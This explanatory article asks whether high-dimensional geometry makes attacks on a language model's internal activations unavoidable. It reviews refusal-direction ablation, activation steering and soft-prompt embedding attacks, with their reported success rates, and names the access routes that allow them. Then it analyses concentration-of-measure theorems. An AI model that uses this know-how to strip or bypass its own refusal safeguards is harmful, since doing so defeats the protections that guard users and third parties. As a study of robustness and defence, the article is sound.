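# Does high-dimensional geometry make attacks on a language model's internal representations unavoidable?

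## What is an attack on internal representations, and what would make it unavoidable?

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. It splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers to assign a probability to every possible next token. Companies that release chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with crimes or weapons. This training works fairly well against people who simply ask, but much less well against someone who can change the numbers inside the model while it runs. Since 2024, several research groups have made models answer requests they would otherwise refuse by changing these numbers.

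One explanation for this is geometric. Each list of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and in many such spaces almost every point lies close to any region that is not tiny, which mathematicians call concentration of measure. If the points where the model goes along with a harmful request form such a region, a short step reaches it from nearly anywhere, and no amount of safety training could change that. Whether the argument works for real language models depends on what counts as a step, how long the step may be, and what "unavoidable" means.

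### A model in two halves

Before the first layer, the model turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Each layer then reads the token's current list and adds two contributions to it, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small network that works on each token separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as a running sum that starts at the embedding. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, an activation consists of 4,096 numbers. This count is the model's width, written as d.

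A language model can be split at any layer into two parts. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, calls them f_before, which turns text into activations, and f_after, which turns activations into output. A person typing a prompt can influence f_after only through f_before. In an attack on internal representations, the attacker adds a perturbation P directly to the activations v that f_before produces, and f_after processes v + P just as it would have processed v.

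Setting a model's activations directly gives an attacker more options than choosing words does. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the maps from layer to layer do not usually cover the whole space, so there are some internal states that no input produces. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, while setting all the numbers in an activation of width 512, at 16 bits each, takes 8,192 bits.

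If f_after is fixed and the model always chooses its most probable next token, as in Arditi and colleagues' tests, every point in activation space leads to exactly one reply. Fort pictures the space as divided into cells, one for each possible output sequence. For refusal, a coarser division into three regions is enough: points that lead to a refusal, points that lead to coherent compliance with the harmful request, and points that lead to nonsense. Flipping the model means moving its activations from the first region to the second.

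Pushing a model's activations too far in a given direction can move it past compliance into nonsense, and counting that nonsense as compliance inflates success rates. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored each reply twice, once by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, because a reply without an apology may still be gibberish. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) had another language model judge the replies and told it to count incoherent ones as safe. Under that rule, Falcon3-7B, one of the models they tested, complied most often under moderate pushes and less often under stronger ones, because the stronger pushes made its replies incoherent.

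### How large is a change?

Two perturbations of the same relative size, meaning the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the activation, can change an activation in quite different ways. For example, the toy activation x = (2, 4, 4, 8) has length √(4 + 16 + 16 + 64) = 10. The perturbation p = (2, −2, 1, 0) has length 3, so its relative size is 0.3. It is at a right angle to x, because multiplying x and p entry by entry and adding the products gives 0. The sum x + p = (4, 2, 5, 8) has length about 10.4 and points about 17 degrees away from x. The perturbation (−0.6, −1.2, −1.2, −2.4) also has length 3, but it points in the opposite direction to x, so adding it shortens the activation to 7 without turning it.

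In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to any given activation, so random perturbations behave like p. They turn the activation by about 14 degrees at relative size 0.25, 45 degrees at 1.0 and 63 degrees at 2.0. Korznikov and colleagues tested strengths from 0.25 to 2.0 times the average activation length at the perturbed layer, so the true relative size for any single token may be somewhat higher or lower.

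A relative size means little without the number of tokens it applies to. Suppose a prompt has a hundred tokens with activations of equal length. If every activation moves by half its length, the prompt as a whole also moves by half its length. If only one activation does, the whole moves by a twentieth of its length. Both experiments could accurately report "0.5". Plain length may also be the wrong measure, because some of the numbers in an activation vary much more than others. Casper and colleagues tried a measure that corrects for this and found no clear difference in their results. This is some reassurance, though it comes from training experiments and not from measuring how far activations must move before the model complies.

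### The kinds of change that researchers study

The earliest place to intervene is the embedding. A model will process any input vectors of the right length, even if they match no real token. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, left the words of each harmful request unchanged and added vectors that corresponded to no word, tuned to draw out an agreeable answer. On Llama 2, this succeeded for 68.5% of harmful requests when they judged only the first reply that opened in the intended way, and for 100% when they counted a success on any attempt along the way. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrases, so nonsense could also count. But the replies scored as more fluent under attack than without it, so nonsense probably accounts for little of the result. The result has limited bearing on geometry because the researchers deliberately put no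 bound on how large the vectors could be.

In steering, an attacker or developer picks a direction v and a strength α, and replaces each activation x at one layer with x + αv for every input and output token. Steering began as a tool for control. Developers use it, for example, to make a model terser or give it a particular tone, and they often take v from a catalogue of directions that seem to represent recognisable concepts.

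Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a given direction of length 1 and leaves the rest. In the toy case, the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) accounts for exactly 1 unit of x, so ablation turns x into (1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 8.5), a change of relative size 0.1. Nobody chooses this size, which depends on how much of the direction the activation contains and so differs from token to token. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction that runs from a model's average activation on harmless requests to its average on harmful ones, and refusals fell sharply in 13 open chat models. They did this at every layer and every token, so their intervention has no single relative size to compare with the strength of a steering vector. They also showed that a permanent edit to the model's weights has exactly the same effect, so ablation can be done either by changing activations during a run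 or by changing the model itself.

### Who can reach a model's activations?

Anyone who has downloaded a language model's weights can attack its internal representations, because running the model means computing its activations on their own machine. Some very capable models have downloadable weights. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

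Access to hosted models is patchier. The interpretability company Goodfire used to sell steering as a service. Korznikov and colleagues used its public interface to turn up a feature labelled "brand identity" at the default strength, and got harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire deprecated the interface in February 2026, according to a notice on its post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) still runs researchers' own interventions on open models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

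Some serving software also accepts embeddings in place of text. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, has such an option, and its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* recommends enabling it only for trusted users because malformed vectors can crash the server. The page doesn't mention refusal. According to AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, the feature is useful when an image encoder or a retrieval pipeline has already produced the vectors. In 2023, Fort singled out those two cases as the most likely routes for an attack in practice, because whoever controls the retrieval system controls activations directly. However, a person who uploads an image controls only the pixels, and can reach only those vectors that the encoder will produce from some image.

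A model's refusals can weaken without an attacker. *Steering Externalities*, a 2026 paper, is about developers who unintentionally weaken them by steering a model towards a harmless goal before offering it to the public. Most people who use commercial chatbots can send only text, so they can exploit a weakness in activation space only if they can reach it through text.

### What "unavoidable" could mean

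For a given model and a harmful prompt q, let r(q) be the relative size of the smallest perturbation that flips the model on q, at a stated layer and on stated tokens. People who call these attacks unavoidable are claiming that r(q) is small, but they can mean for a single prompt or for most prompts, and the evidence often falls between these two claims. For example, Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 concept directions, one at a time, against 100 harmful prompts. Of these directions, 817 flipped the model on at least one prompt, while the most effective flipped it on 35. These results don't show how r(q) is distributed, because r(q) allows a different perturbation for each prompt. It could be small for every prompt even if no single vector worked on all of them.

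The claim that attacks are unavoidable can be about existing models or all possible ones. Thirteen chat models that lose their refusals are evidence that their training methods leave refusal fragile, but not that an untried method would also fail. Only a theorem can establish the claim for models that do not yet exist, and it applies only to those that satisfy its assumptions. The universal claim is also easier to refute, because a single usable model with a large r(q) on most harmful prompts would be enough.

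A flipping perturbation might exist but be too hard to find, in which case the geometry would matter little for security. So far, people who hold the weights have been able to find such perturbations quickly. Schwinn and colleagues report breaking models orders of magnitude faster than earlier attacks that worked on text. The difficulty of searching also matters when a developer tests a defence. A failed search doesn't prove that r(q) is large for the defended model, because the search may have been poor.

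The last thing to specify is the perturbation's size, because without a limit on it the question has no content. Suppose the model refuses a prompt whose activations are x, but would write out the forbidden answer from some other point y in the space. Adding the perturbation y − x moves the activations to y, regardless of the model's training or the number of dimensions. Such points are easy to find in a model with any flexibility. Fort found that the activations of a single token could dictate up to about a hundred of the following tokens, word for word. At that extreme the attacker is in effect writing the answer, and the model is only repeating it. The only models safe from an unlimited perturbation are those with no compliance region to reach, such as one that refuses everything or, conceivably, one that never learned the dangerous material and could only repeat what the attacker supplied.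 A model that refuses everything is useless, so any serious version of the claim has to be about usable models, meaning ones that answer ordinary requests competently.

Defining an attack on activations requires a standard for how small a perturbation must be to be interesting. In image recognition, where this line of research began, the usual standard is human vision. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people see the same thing while the classifier changes its answer. People don't look at activations, so a different standard is needed. One option is the largest perturbation that leaves the model's abilities intact. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with random directions and a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B lost less than one percentage point at relative size 0.75, while Qwen2.5 7B tolerated perturbations only up to 0.5. That seems too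 generous as a definition of "small", since a random perturbation of 0.75 turns an activation by 37 degrees. A stricter standard is the distance between a model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones, which Arditi and colleagues compute to find their refusal direction. A perturbation longer than that distance moves the activation as far as a real change of subject would, so a change in the reply would not be surprising.

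The question is therefore whether the number of dimensions alone guarantees that there is a small relative size at which some perturbation flips every usable model on most harmful prompts. The main reason to suspect that it does comes from isoperimetric inequalities, the theorems behind concentration of measure. But present models may flip at small sizes because of how developers trained them, and a differently trained model of the same width might not.

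## What do the concentration-of-measure theorems prove?

In 2018, several groups of researchers proved that if data are spread out in certain ways in a high-dimensional space, every classifier can be made to change its answer on most inputs by altering them slightly. A classifier is any rule that gives one label to each point in the space. Most of the researchers were thinking of images, but f_after, the second half of a language model, also fits this definition if we label each activation by the kind of reply it leads to.

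### Almost all of a sphere lies near its equator

The band within 1.75 degrees of the equator covers about 3% of the surface of a globe, but about 95% of the surface of a sphere in 4,096 dimensions. This is because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1 on a sphere of radius 1, so each square averages 1/n. A typical coordinate is therefore about 1/√n in size, or 1/64 when n = 4,096. A point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates, so it is almost always small. Any direction can serve as the pole, so nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator.

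Now take half of the sphere and add every point within an angle ε of it. The added strip runs along the equator, where most of the remaining area is, so even a narrow strip takes in almost everything. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a bound that Milman and Schechtman derived in 1986. With ε in radians, the enlarged half-sphere covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

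of the surface.

The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, which goes back to Paul Lévy, extends this to regions of other shapes. If a region covers at least half of the sphere, then adding all points within ε of it produces a region at least as large as a half-sphere enlarged in the same way. A half-sphere has the shortest border possible for its area, so a region of the same area that is ragged or split into many pieces has a longer border and grows faster.

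### From a half-sphere to every classifier

Shafahi and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns classes of data on a sphere, each with its own probability distribution. For one class, let V be its peak density relative to a uniform spread. V is 1 if the class's members spread evenly over the whole sphere, and 2 if they spread evenly over half of it. Suppose the classifier gives this class's label to a region R that covers at most half of the sphere. The proof then takes four steps:

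1. Since R covers at most half of the sphere, the points outside R cover at least half.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points outside R and everything within ε of them cover at least 1 − δ of the sphere, where δ = √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).
3. A member of the class is safe only if it lies inside R, so that the classifier gets it right, and is more than ε away from every point outside R. The safe points are what step 2 left uncovered, so they make up at most δ of the sphere.
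4. The class is nowhere more than V times as dense as a uniform spread, so a random member lands on a safe point with probability at most V·δ.

So with probability at least 1 − V·δ, a random member of the class is either misclassified or within angle ε of a point with a different label. The proof depends on the classifier only through how much of the sphere it assigns to the class.

For n = 4,096, V = 1 and ε = 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees), the exponent is −4,095 × 0.0025 / 2, or about −5.12. That makes δ about 0.0037 and the guaranteed probability about 99.6%. If the classifier gets 99% of the class right, at least 98.6% of the members are both correctly labelled and within 0.05 radians of a point that it labels differently. The straight-line distance at such a small angle is also 0.05, so a push that far has a relative size of 0.05. The weakest push that Korznikov and colleagues tried on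 real models was five times as large.

The guarantee depends on n and ε as follows, still with V = 1:

| Dimensions n | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% | 99.6% |
| 4,096 | 90.1% | 99.6% | over 99.9999% |
| 16,384 | 99.96% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Doubling the angle has almost the same effect as quadrupling the number of dimensions, so the angle needed for a given guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A larger V weakens the guarantee in direct proportion. At n = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee disappears once V reaches about 267, meaning the class is about 267 times as dense at its peak as a uniform spread.

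### A changed answer need not be a wrong one

Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point that the classifier labels differently as an adversarial example, even if the new label is correct. Suppose a classifier perfectly identifies whether a point is in the northern or southern half of the sphere. Theorem 1 still applies, and nearly every northern point lies within 0.05 of a point that the classifier labels southern. But those points are southern, so the classifier's labels are correct.

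*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), a study of adversarial images that also reviews these theorems, sorts the results by how they define a successful attack. Some require only that the model's answer change, others that the answer be wrong for the altered input, and others that it be wrong for the original input. For photographs the three definitions nearly coincide, because a tiny change rarely alters what a photograph shows. For activations they could differ, because a perturbation might turn the activation of a harmful request into one that a harmless request would have produced. A helpful reply generated from that activation would be of no use to an attacker.

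A model pushed out of the refusal region may also produce nonsense instead of complying. Shafahi and colleagues discuss a similar case, a classifier that may answer "I don't know". It could avoid wrong answers under attack, though an attacker could still push many inputs into the "don't know" region. So even if its assumptions hold, Theorem 1 alone does not guarantee that an attack can turn refusal into compliance. That would require a result about reaching the compliance region specifically, which may be small.

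### The cube, where the same result looks different

If an image has n pixels and each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, the image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Shafahi and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers this case. For a class whose label takes up at most half of the cube's volume, a random member is misclassified or has a differently labelled point within distance ε with probability at least

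1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the class's peak density. (The published statement has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

The cube has no single slowest-growing shape like the half-sphere, so the proof uses vectors whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard bell curve. For these vectors, the slowest-growing region is everything on one side of a flat cut. Replacing each coordinate with its percentile turns the vectors into evenly spread points in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. A step of length ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as much of the distribution as a step of about 2.5ε among the bell-curve vectors, where the exact growth is known.

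For a class spread evenly over the cube, ε = 1 gives 99.3%. The formula does not contain n, so this figure is the same in four dimensions as in 4,096. But the cube's diameter, the distance between opposite corners, is √n, so a step of 1 is half the diameter in four dimensions and one sixty-fourth of it in 4,096. A typical point of the larger cube is about 37 from the origin, and the step is about 0.027 of that distance. So the change is again small only relative to distances that grow as √n.

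The guarantee also depends on how we measure the change. If an attacker may alter only a few coordinates, but by any amount that stays inside the cube, changing 150 of 4,096 is enough for a guarantee of 99.2%. If the limit is on the largest change to any coordinate, Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the cube becomes very weak unless the class's label takes up only a tiny part of the volume.

### Theorems that start from an existing mistake

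Several other theorems apply to classifiers that already make some mistakes, and show that most inputs must then be close to a misclassified point. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point came from. They proved that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard bell curve lies. For p = 99%, that value is 2.33, so the bound is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.036 in 4,096.

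The reason is again the isoperimetric inequality. Misclassified points are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single round cap around a pole. But in high dimensions, a cap that covers even 1% of the sphere's surface reaches almost to the equator, and nearly all the other points are near it.

In 500 dimensions, one of Gilmer and colleagues' networks made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but a search confined to the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. That is close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A test that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that there are none near the test points.

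This theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes, and such classifiers exist for this task. A simpler network, trained on a practically unlimited supply of fresh points, reached an exact solution. In principle, a classifier could place its boundary midway between the spheres, so that no change shorter than 0.15 would alter any answer, however many dimensions there were. High dimension is harmless here because there is a gap between the two classes, whereas in Theorem 1 a class that fills a good part of the sphere leaves no room for a gap.

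Real data may also allow more robustness than networks achieve. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains about 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. The mistakes of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average, so the network was much more fragile than its error rate alone required.

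*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives an argument that applies to any space with a distance and a probability distribution, not only to spheres. Let α(b) be the largest share of the space that can lie more than b away from a region containing at least half of it. If a classifier's mistakes have probability greater than α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of a mistake. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from every mistake would make up at least half of the space. The mistakes would all lie more than b away from that region, so their probability could be at most α(b), which contradicts the assumption. Since the inputs within b of a mistake make up more than half of the space, all but at most α(b₂) of inputs lie within b + b₂ of a mistake.

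This covers the sphere, the cube, normally distributed data, random permutations and any inputs with independent coordinates. Because it is so general, the distances it gives are somewhat larger than those from an exact isoperimetric inequality.

As Mahloujifar and colleagues note, "mistake" can mean any undesired event, so the argument can also be applied to harmful compliance. Suppose activations are spread evenly over a sphere in 4,096 dimensions, and coherent compliance with a given harmful request occupies one millionth of it. Using the half-sphere bound for α, a step of relative size about 0.08 is enough to reach that region from half of all activations. Adding another 0.045, for a total of about 0.13, makes it enough for 99% of them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use a related argument to show that, under similar assumptions, forcing one chosen label takes only a slightly larger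 perturbation than forcing any change of label. This is the strongest form of the geometric argument because it doesn't require compliance to be common.

A millionth of a high-dimensional sphere is still a large region, however. By comparison, all the points within 30 degrees of a given activation make up less than one part in 10^1,200 of the sphere. Most other points are about 60 degrees from that region, a relative size of about 1. A region can therefore extend widely around a particular activation and still be far too small for these theorems to show that most points are close to it.

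### Data with other shapes

Real images do not fill a sphere or a cube evenly, so *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a generator makes each image from k random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It also assumes that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving its input by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t for some constant L. If no label covers more than half of the images, the fraction of images that have a differently labelled image within distance η is at least 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)). For η = 2L this is about 83%. The generator can also make the altered image, so the result doesn't rely on unnatural noise.

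After rescaling, the typical image has a length of about √k, which we compare with 2L. This length depends on k rather than the number of pixels. A million-pixel image made from ten random numbers (k = 10) has a typical length of only about 3 in these units, so if L = 1, a change of 2 is not small.

Fawzi and colleagues also point out that their theorem holds for every classifier, including human vision. They conclude that if people are robust to small changes in images, no smooth generator with a large k can describe natural images. Similarly, if a language model's refusals turned out to be robust, the result would still be true, but the model's activations would not meet the theorem's assumptions.

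In a paper that unifies much of this work, Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the particular shapes with a single condition. Write μ for the distribution of one class and ν for any other distribution. The condition is

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √(2·KL(ν‖μ)),

where W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that probability must travel to turn μ into ν, and KL is a standard measure of how much the two differ. The constant σ acts as the natural noise level of the class. When the condition holds, the critical size of a perturbation is σ·√(2·log(1/err)), where err is the classifier's ordinary error rate on the class. Beyond that size, the accuracy under attack falls towards zero at the rate of a bell curve's tail.

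The results for spheres, cubes and smooth generators follow as special cases. The formula also shows that ordinary accuracy helps little. Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, raises the critical size only from about 3.0σ to about 5.3σ.

With no errors, the critical size becomes infinite and this bound sets no limit. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) later derived limits that apply even to a classifier that is perfect on unaltered data. If a member of one class lies within 2ε of a member of another, an attacker can move either of them to the point halfway between. The classifier must give that point one label, which will be wrong for one of the two. The more such pairs there are, the more errors every classifier must make under attack. Dohmatob lists Shafahi and colleagues' work among the results that depend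 on ordinary errors, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues take it to cover perfect classifiers too. The second reading is right, since the proof of Shafahi and colleagues' Theorem 1 never uses an error rate. For a perfect classifier, though, "adversarial" may mean only that the input has crossed a true boundary between classes.

### Any classifier, but not any data

All of these arguments hold regardless of how a classifier works or how it was trained. For images, if the assumptions hold, no training method can remove the weakness, because training doesn't change how the images are distributed. In a language model, however, the activations that f_after receives come from f_before, which developers also train. A training method could therefore in principle make the model robust by changing how its activations are distributed, without contradicting any of the theorems.

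The proofs also show only that a perturbation exists. They compare the sizes of regions, so they don't provide a way to find the perturbation for a particular input. Shafahi and colleagues therefore list computational difficulty as a possible protection. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later narrowed that possibility by giving attacks that run in polynomial time (time bounded by a power of the input's size), provided the classifier's initial error rate is not negligible.

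All the theorems require data that are spread out, and a large n does not ensure this. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging images of digits by repeating each pixel leaves the fundamental limits on robustness unchanged, provided the perturbation is scaled up with the image. In *Can We Rely on AI?*, Higham (2023) suggests estimating the real dimension of the data at each layer of a network and reducing it if necessary. The real dimension may be much lower than the nominal one.

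In Dohmatob's formula, the critical relative size depends on how evenly activations vary across directions. Suppose activations follow a bell curve centred on zero in 4,096 dimensions, and let σ be the standard deviation along the widest direction. If activations vary equally in every direction, σ is 1/64 of their typical length, and the critical relative size for a classifier with a 1% error rate is about 0.05. If a quarter of the total variance lies along one direction, σ is half the typical length and the critical relative size rises to about 1.5. The theorem then no longer guarantees that a small perturbation exists, even though the number of dimensions is the same.

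## Do a model's activations meet the theorems' assumptions?

The theorems still apply to data that are only slightly uneven. Suppose a class keeps to one side of the sphere along each of nine perpendicular directions. It then fills 1/512 of the surface, so V, its peak density relative to an even spread, is 512. In 4,096 dimensions, there is then no guarantee for a step of 0.05 radians, but a step of 0.071 radians brings it back to 99%. V makes a real difference only if it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

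### Robust classifiers need classes with very little volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume. They assume that the data lie inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if at most a share δ of the data is misclassified or within distance ε of a point that gets the wrong label. If such a classifier exists, at least one class has a share of 1 − δ or more of its data inside a set whose volume is at most exp(−nε) times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

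The proof removes from that region everything within ε of its border, and only the remaining points are safe. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a close relative of the isoperimetric inequality, limits their volume to at most (1 − ε)^n of the original region's. For n = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, that is less than one part in 10^91. Shrinking a ball's radius by 5% reduces its volume by the same factor, so fractions this small are common in thousands of dimensions.

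Small volume is not enough, because two classes could crowd into the same small set. Pal and colleagues' second theorem therefore adds separation. Each class must have a set that holds at least 1 − δ of its members, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier then exists that fails on at most δ + γ of the data under attacks of size ε. It gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set, except where two such zones overlap. (Pal and colleagues call these data "concentrated", which is confusing next to concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead.)

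In Pal and colleagues' example on the sphere, one class's points lie at angles spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 radians from a pole, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density is infinite at the pole, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee for it. Pal and colleagues put the classifier's boundary at 0.1 radians, the edge of the first class, so a step of 0.05 radians still moves half of that class across. A boundary farther out would be much harder to cross. In 4,096 dimensions, almost all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 radians from the pole, so a boundary at 0.8 radians would be at least 0.7 radians (40 degrees) from the whole first class and from all but a few millionths of the second.

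### When a class fills a cap, the number of dimensions cancels

Suppose the activations of harmful requests spread evenly over a cap, meaning all points within an angle θ of some central direction. The cap's share of the sphere is roughly sin(θ)^(n−1), apart from a factor of order √n that hardly matters here, so V is about sin(θ)^−(n−1). Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee is 1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2). Since V now grows exponentially at a rate set by θ, and the last factor shrinks exponentially at a rate set by ε, the guarantee rises above zero only when

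ε > √(2·ln(1/sin θ)).

This condition does not depend on n. For θ = 60°, sin θ is 0.866 and ln(1/0.866) is 0.144, so ε must exceed √0.288, or about 0.54 radians (31 degrees). This is close to the true minimum, because a classifier could use the equator as its boundary. The equator is 30 degrees from the rim of the cap, so no step shorter than 30 degrees would change the label of any point in the cap.

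| Radius of the cap | Step at which the guarantee begins | Distance from the rim to the equator |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 47.7° | 45° |
| 60° | 30.7° | 30° |
| 75° | 15.1° | 15° |
| 85° | 5.0° | 5° |

The step for a class in a cap, unlike the step for an evenly spread class, does not depend on the model's width. It is small only if the cap nearly fills a half-sphere.

### Activations share a cone

Activations of ordinary text tend to point in similar directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports the average cosine between random pairs of activations in 21 base models (models without chat training), using sentences in ten languages. At the layers where the languages overlapped most, this average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. An average cosine of c between pairs means an average cosine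 of √c to their common direction, so these activations typically lie between 6 and 22 degrees from that direction.

The cone can be much wider. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, took the last token's activation from each of 10,000 text passages. The average cosine between these activations was about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and about 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B, although all three models have a width of 4,096. These cosines correspond to angles of 63 and 27 degrees from the cone's centre. If harmful requests filled a 63-degree cap, Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee would begin only at changes of 27 degrees, compared with the 2.9 degrees that suffice for evenly spread data.

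But harmful and harmless requests may share the same narrow cone, in which case the cone doesn't separate them. The theorems could still apply to the remainder of each activation after subtracting the common mean. If the average cosine is 0.8 and activations have equal length, this remainder is about 0.45 times as long as the activation. If the remainders spread evenly in all directions, a step of 0.05 times their length would be enough to flip most of them under the conditions of Theorem 1. That step is 0.022 times the length of the whole activation, so a shared cone could make the attack easier.

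### How many directions do activations use?

Models differ greatly in how evenly their activations spread once the mean is subtracted. In Qwen3-8B, at the layer where languages overlapped most, Holmström and colleagues found that two directions contained 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B had the same average cosine of 0.99, but it took 3,477 directions to account for 98% of its variance. OPT's mean-subtracted activations therefore look much more like the evenly spread data in the theorems than Qwen's do.

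For Qwen, at least one of the two directions must account for 49% of the variance. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, Dohmatob's formula then gives a critical perturbation of more than twice the typical distance from the mean, which is not small.

However, a model can use directions in which its activations hardly vary. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the language of a text from its activations. At the layers where languages overlapped most, classifiers given only the high-variance directions did no better than chance, while those given only the remaining directions were right 96–99% of the time. A model may also represent harmfulness in low-variance directions. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that the direction from harmless to harmful requests was on average 82 degrees away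 from the main direction of variation among harmless ones. If refusal depends on low-variance directions, an attacker can cross the whole range of normal values along them with a short step. The theorems might then apply within those directions alone, provided that activations spread evenly enough across them, but the 98% figure is not enough to determine whether they do.

Researchers often summarise the shape of such data by its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe it near a typical point. They commonly estimate this by comparing the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, because each layer stretches distances by at most a constant factor. But in all three models they tested, the estimates rise in the early layers, so the estimates must reflect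 something else, and Schulte and Rügamer found that they closely follow how evenly variance spreads across directions.

The estimates don't give the number of dimensions to use in the theorems, but they can still be useful. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) applied them to the tokens within each prompt and found that a linear classifier could use the estimates from all layers to help tell malicious prompts from benign ones.

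Strictly speaking, that number is zero. There are only countably many finite sequences of tokens, so text can produce only countably many activations, and Schulte and Rügamer point out that a countable set has dimension zero. The density V is then infinite, and Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing for any language model. This is more a technicality than a defence, because a countable set can still come arbitrarily close to every point in a space, as the fractions do on a line. A dimension defined by ever smaller distances doesn't measure how activations fill the space at the scale of a realistic perturbation, which is what matters here.

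### Are harmful and harmless requests far apart?

Pal and colleagues' second theorem requires a gap between the classes, and the evidence for one is mixed. Llorente-Saguer fitted a single direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of 12 small models. On average, a random harmful request scored higher along this direction than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. With a cut-off that allowed only 1% of harmless requests to count as harmful, the direction caught 79.7% of the harmful ones. Most of the difference between the classes lay along one line. After Llorente-Saguer removed a closely related direction and fitted a new one in four chat models, the harmful request scored higher only 59.8% of the time on average, where chance is 50%.

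These scores depend on order, not distance, so they would be the same whether harmful requests were just beyond the cut-off or far beyond it. If the two groups form similar clouds whose centres are 10% of an activation's length apart, a typical harmful request is only 5% of that length from the midpoint, and even a perfectly placed boundary gives little protection. Llorente-Saguer also summarised each request by taking the largest value of each coordinate across its tokens, so the result may not be the activation of any token. The direction depends heavily on such choices. A direction fitted to the prompt's last token, as in Arditi and colleagues' method for finding the refusal direction, was about 73 degrees away from Llorente-Saguer's.

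Part of the separation may also come from wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained classifiers on the activations of four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". When tested on a separate set of benign requests that sound harmful, the classifiers labelled 29% to 42% as unsafe. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) notes that wording may have affected its results too, since its harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and used different words. In that study, refused harmless requests also varied in more directions than refused harmful ones, so a description of one group may not fit the other.

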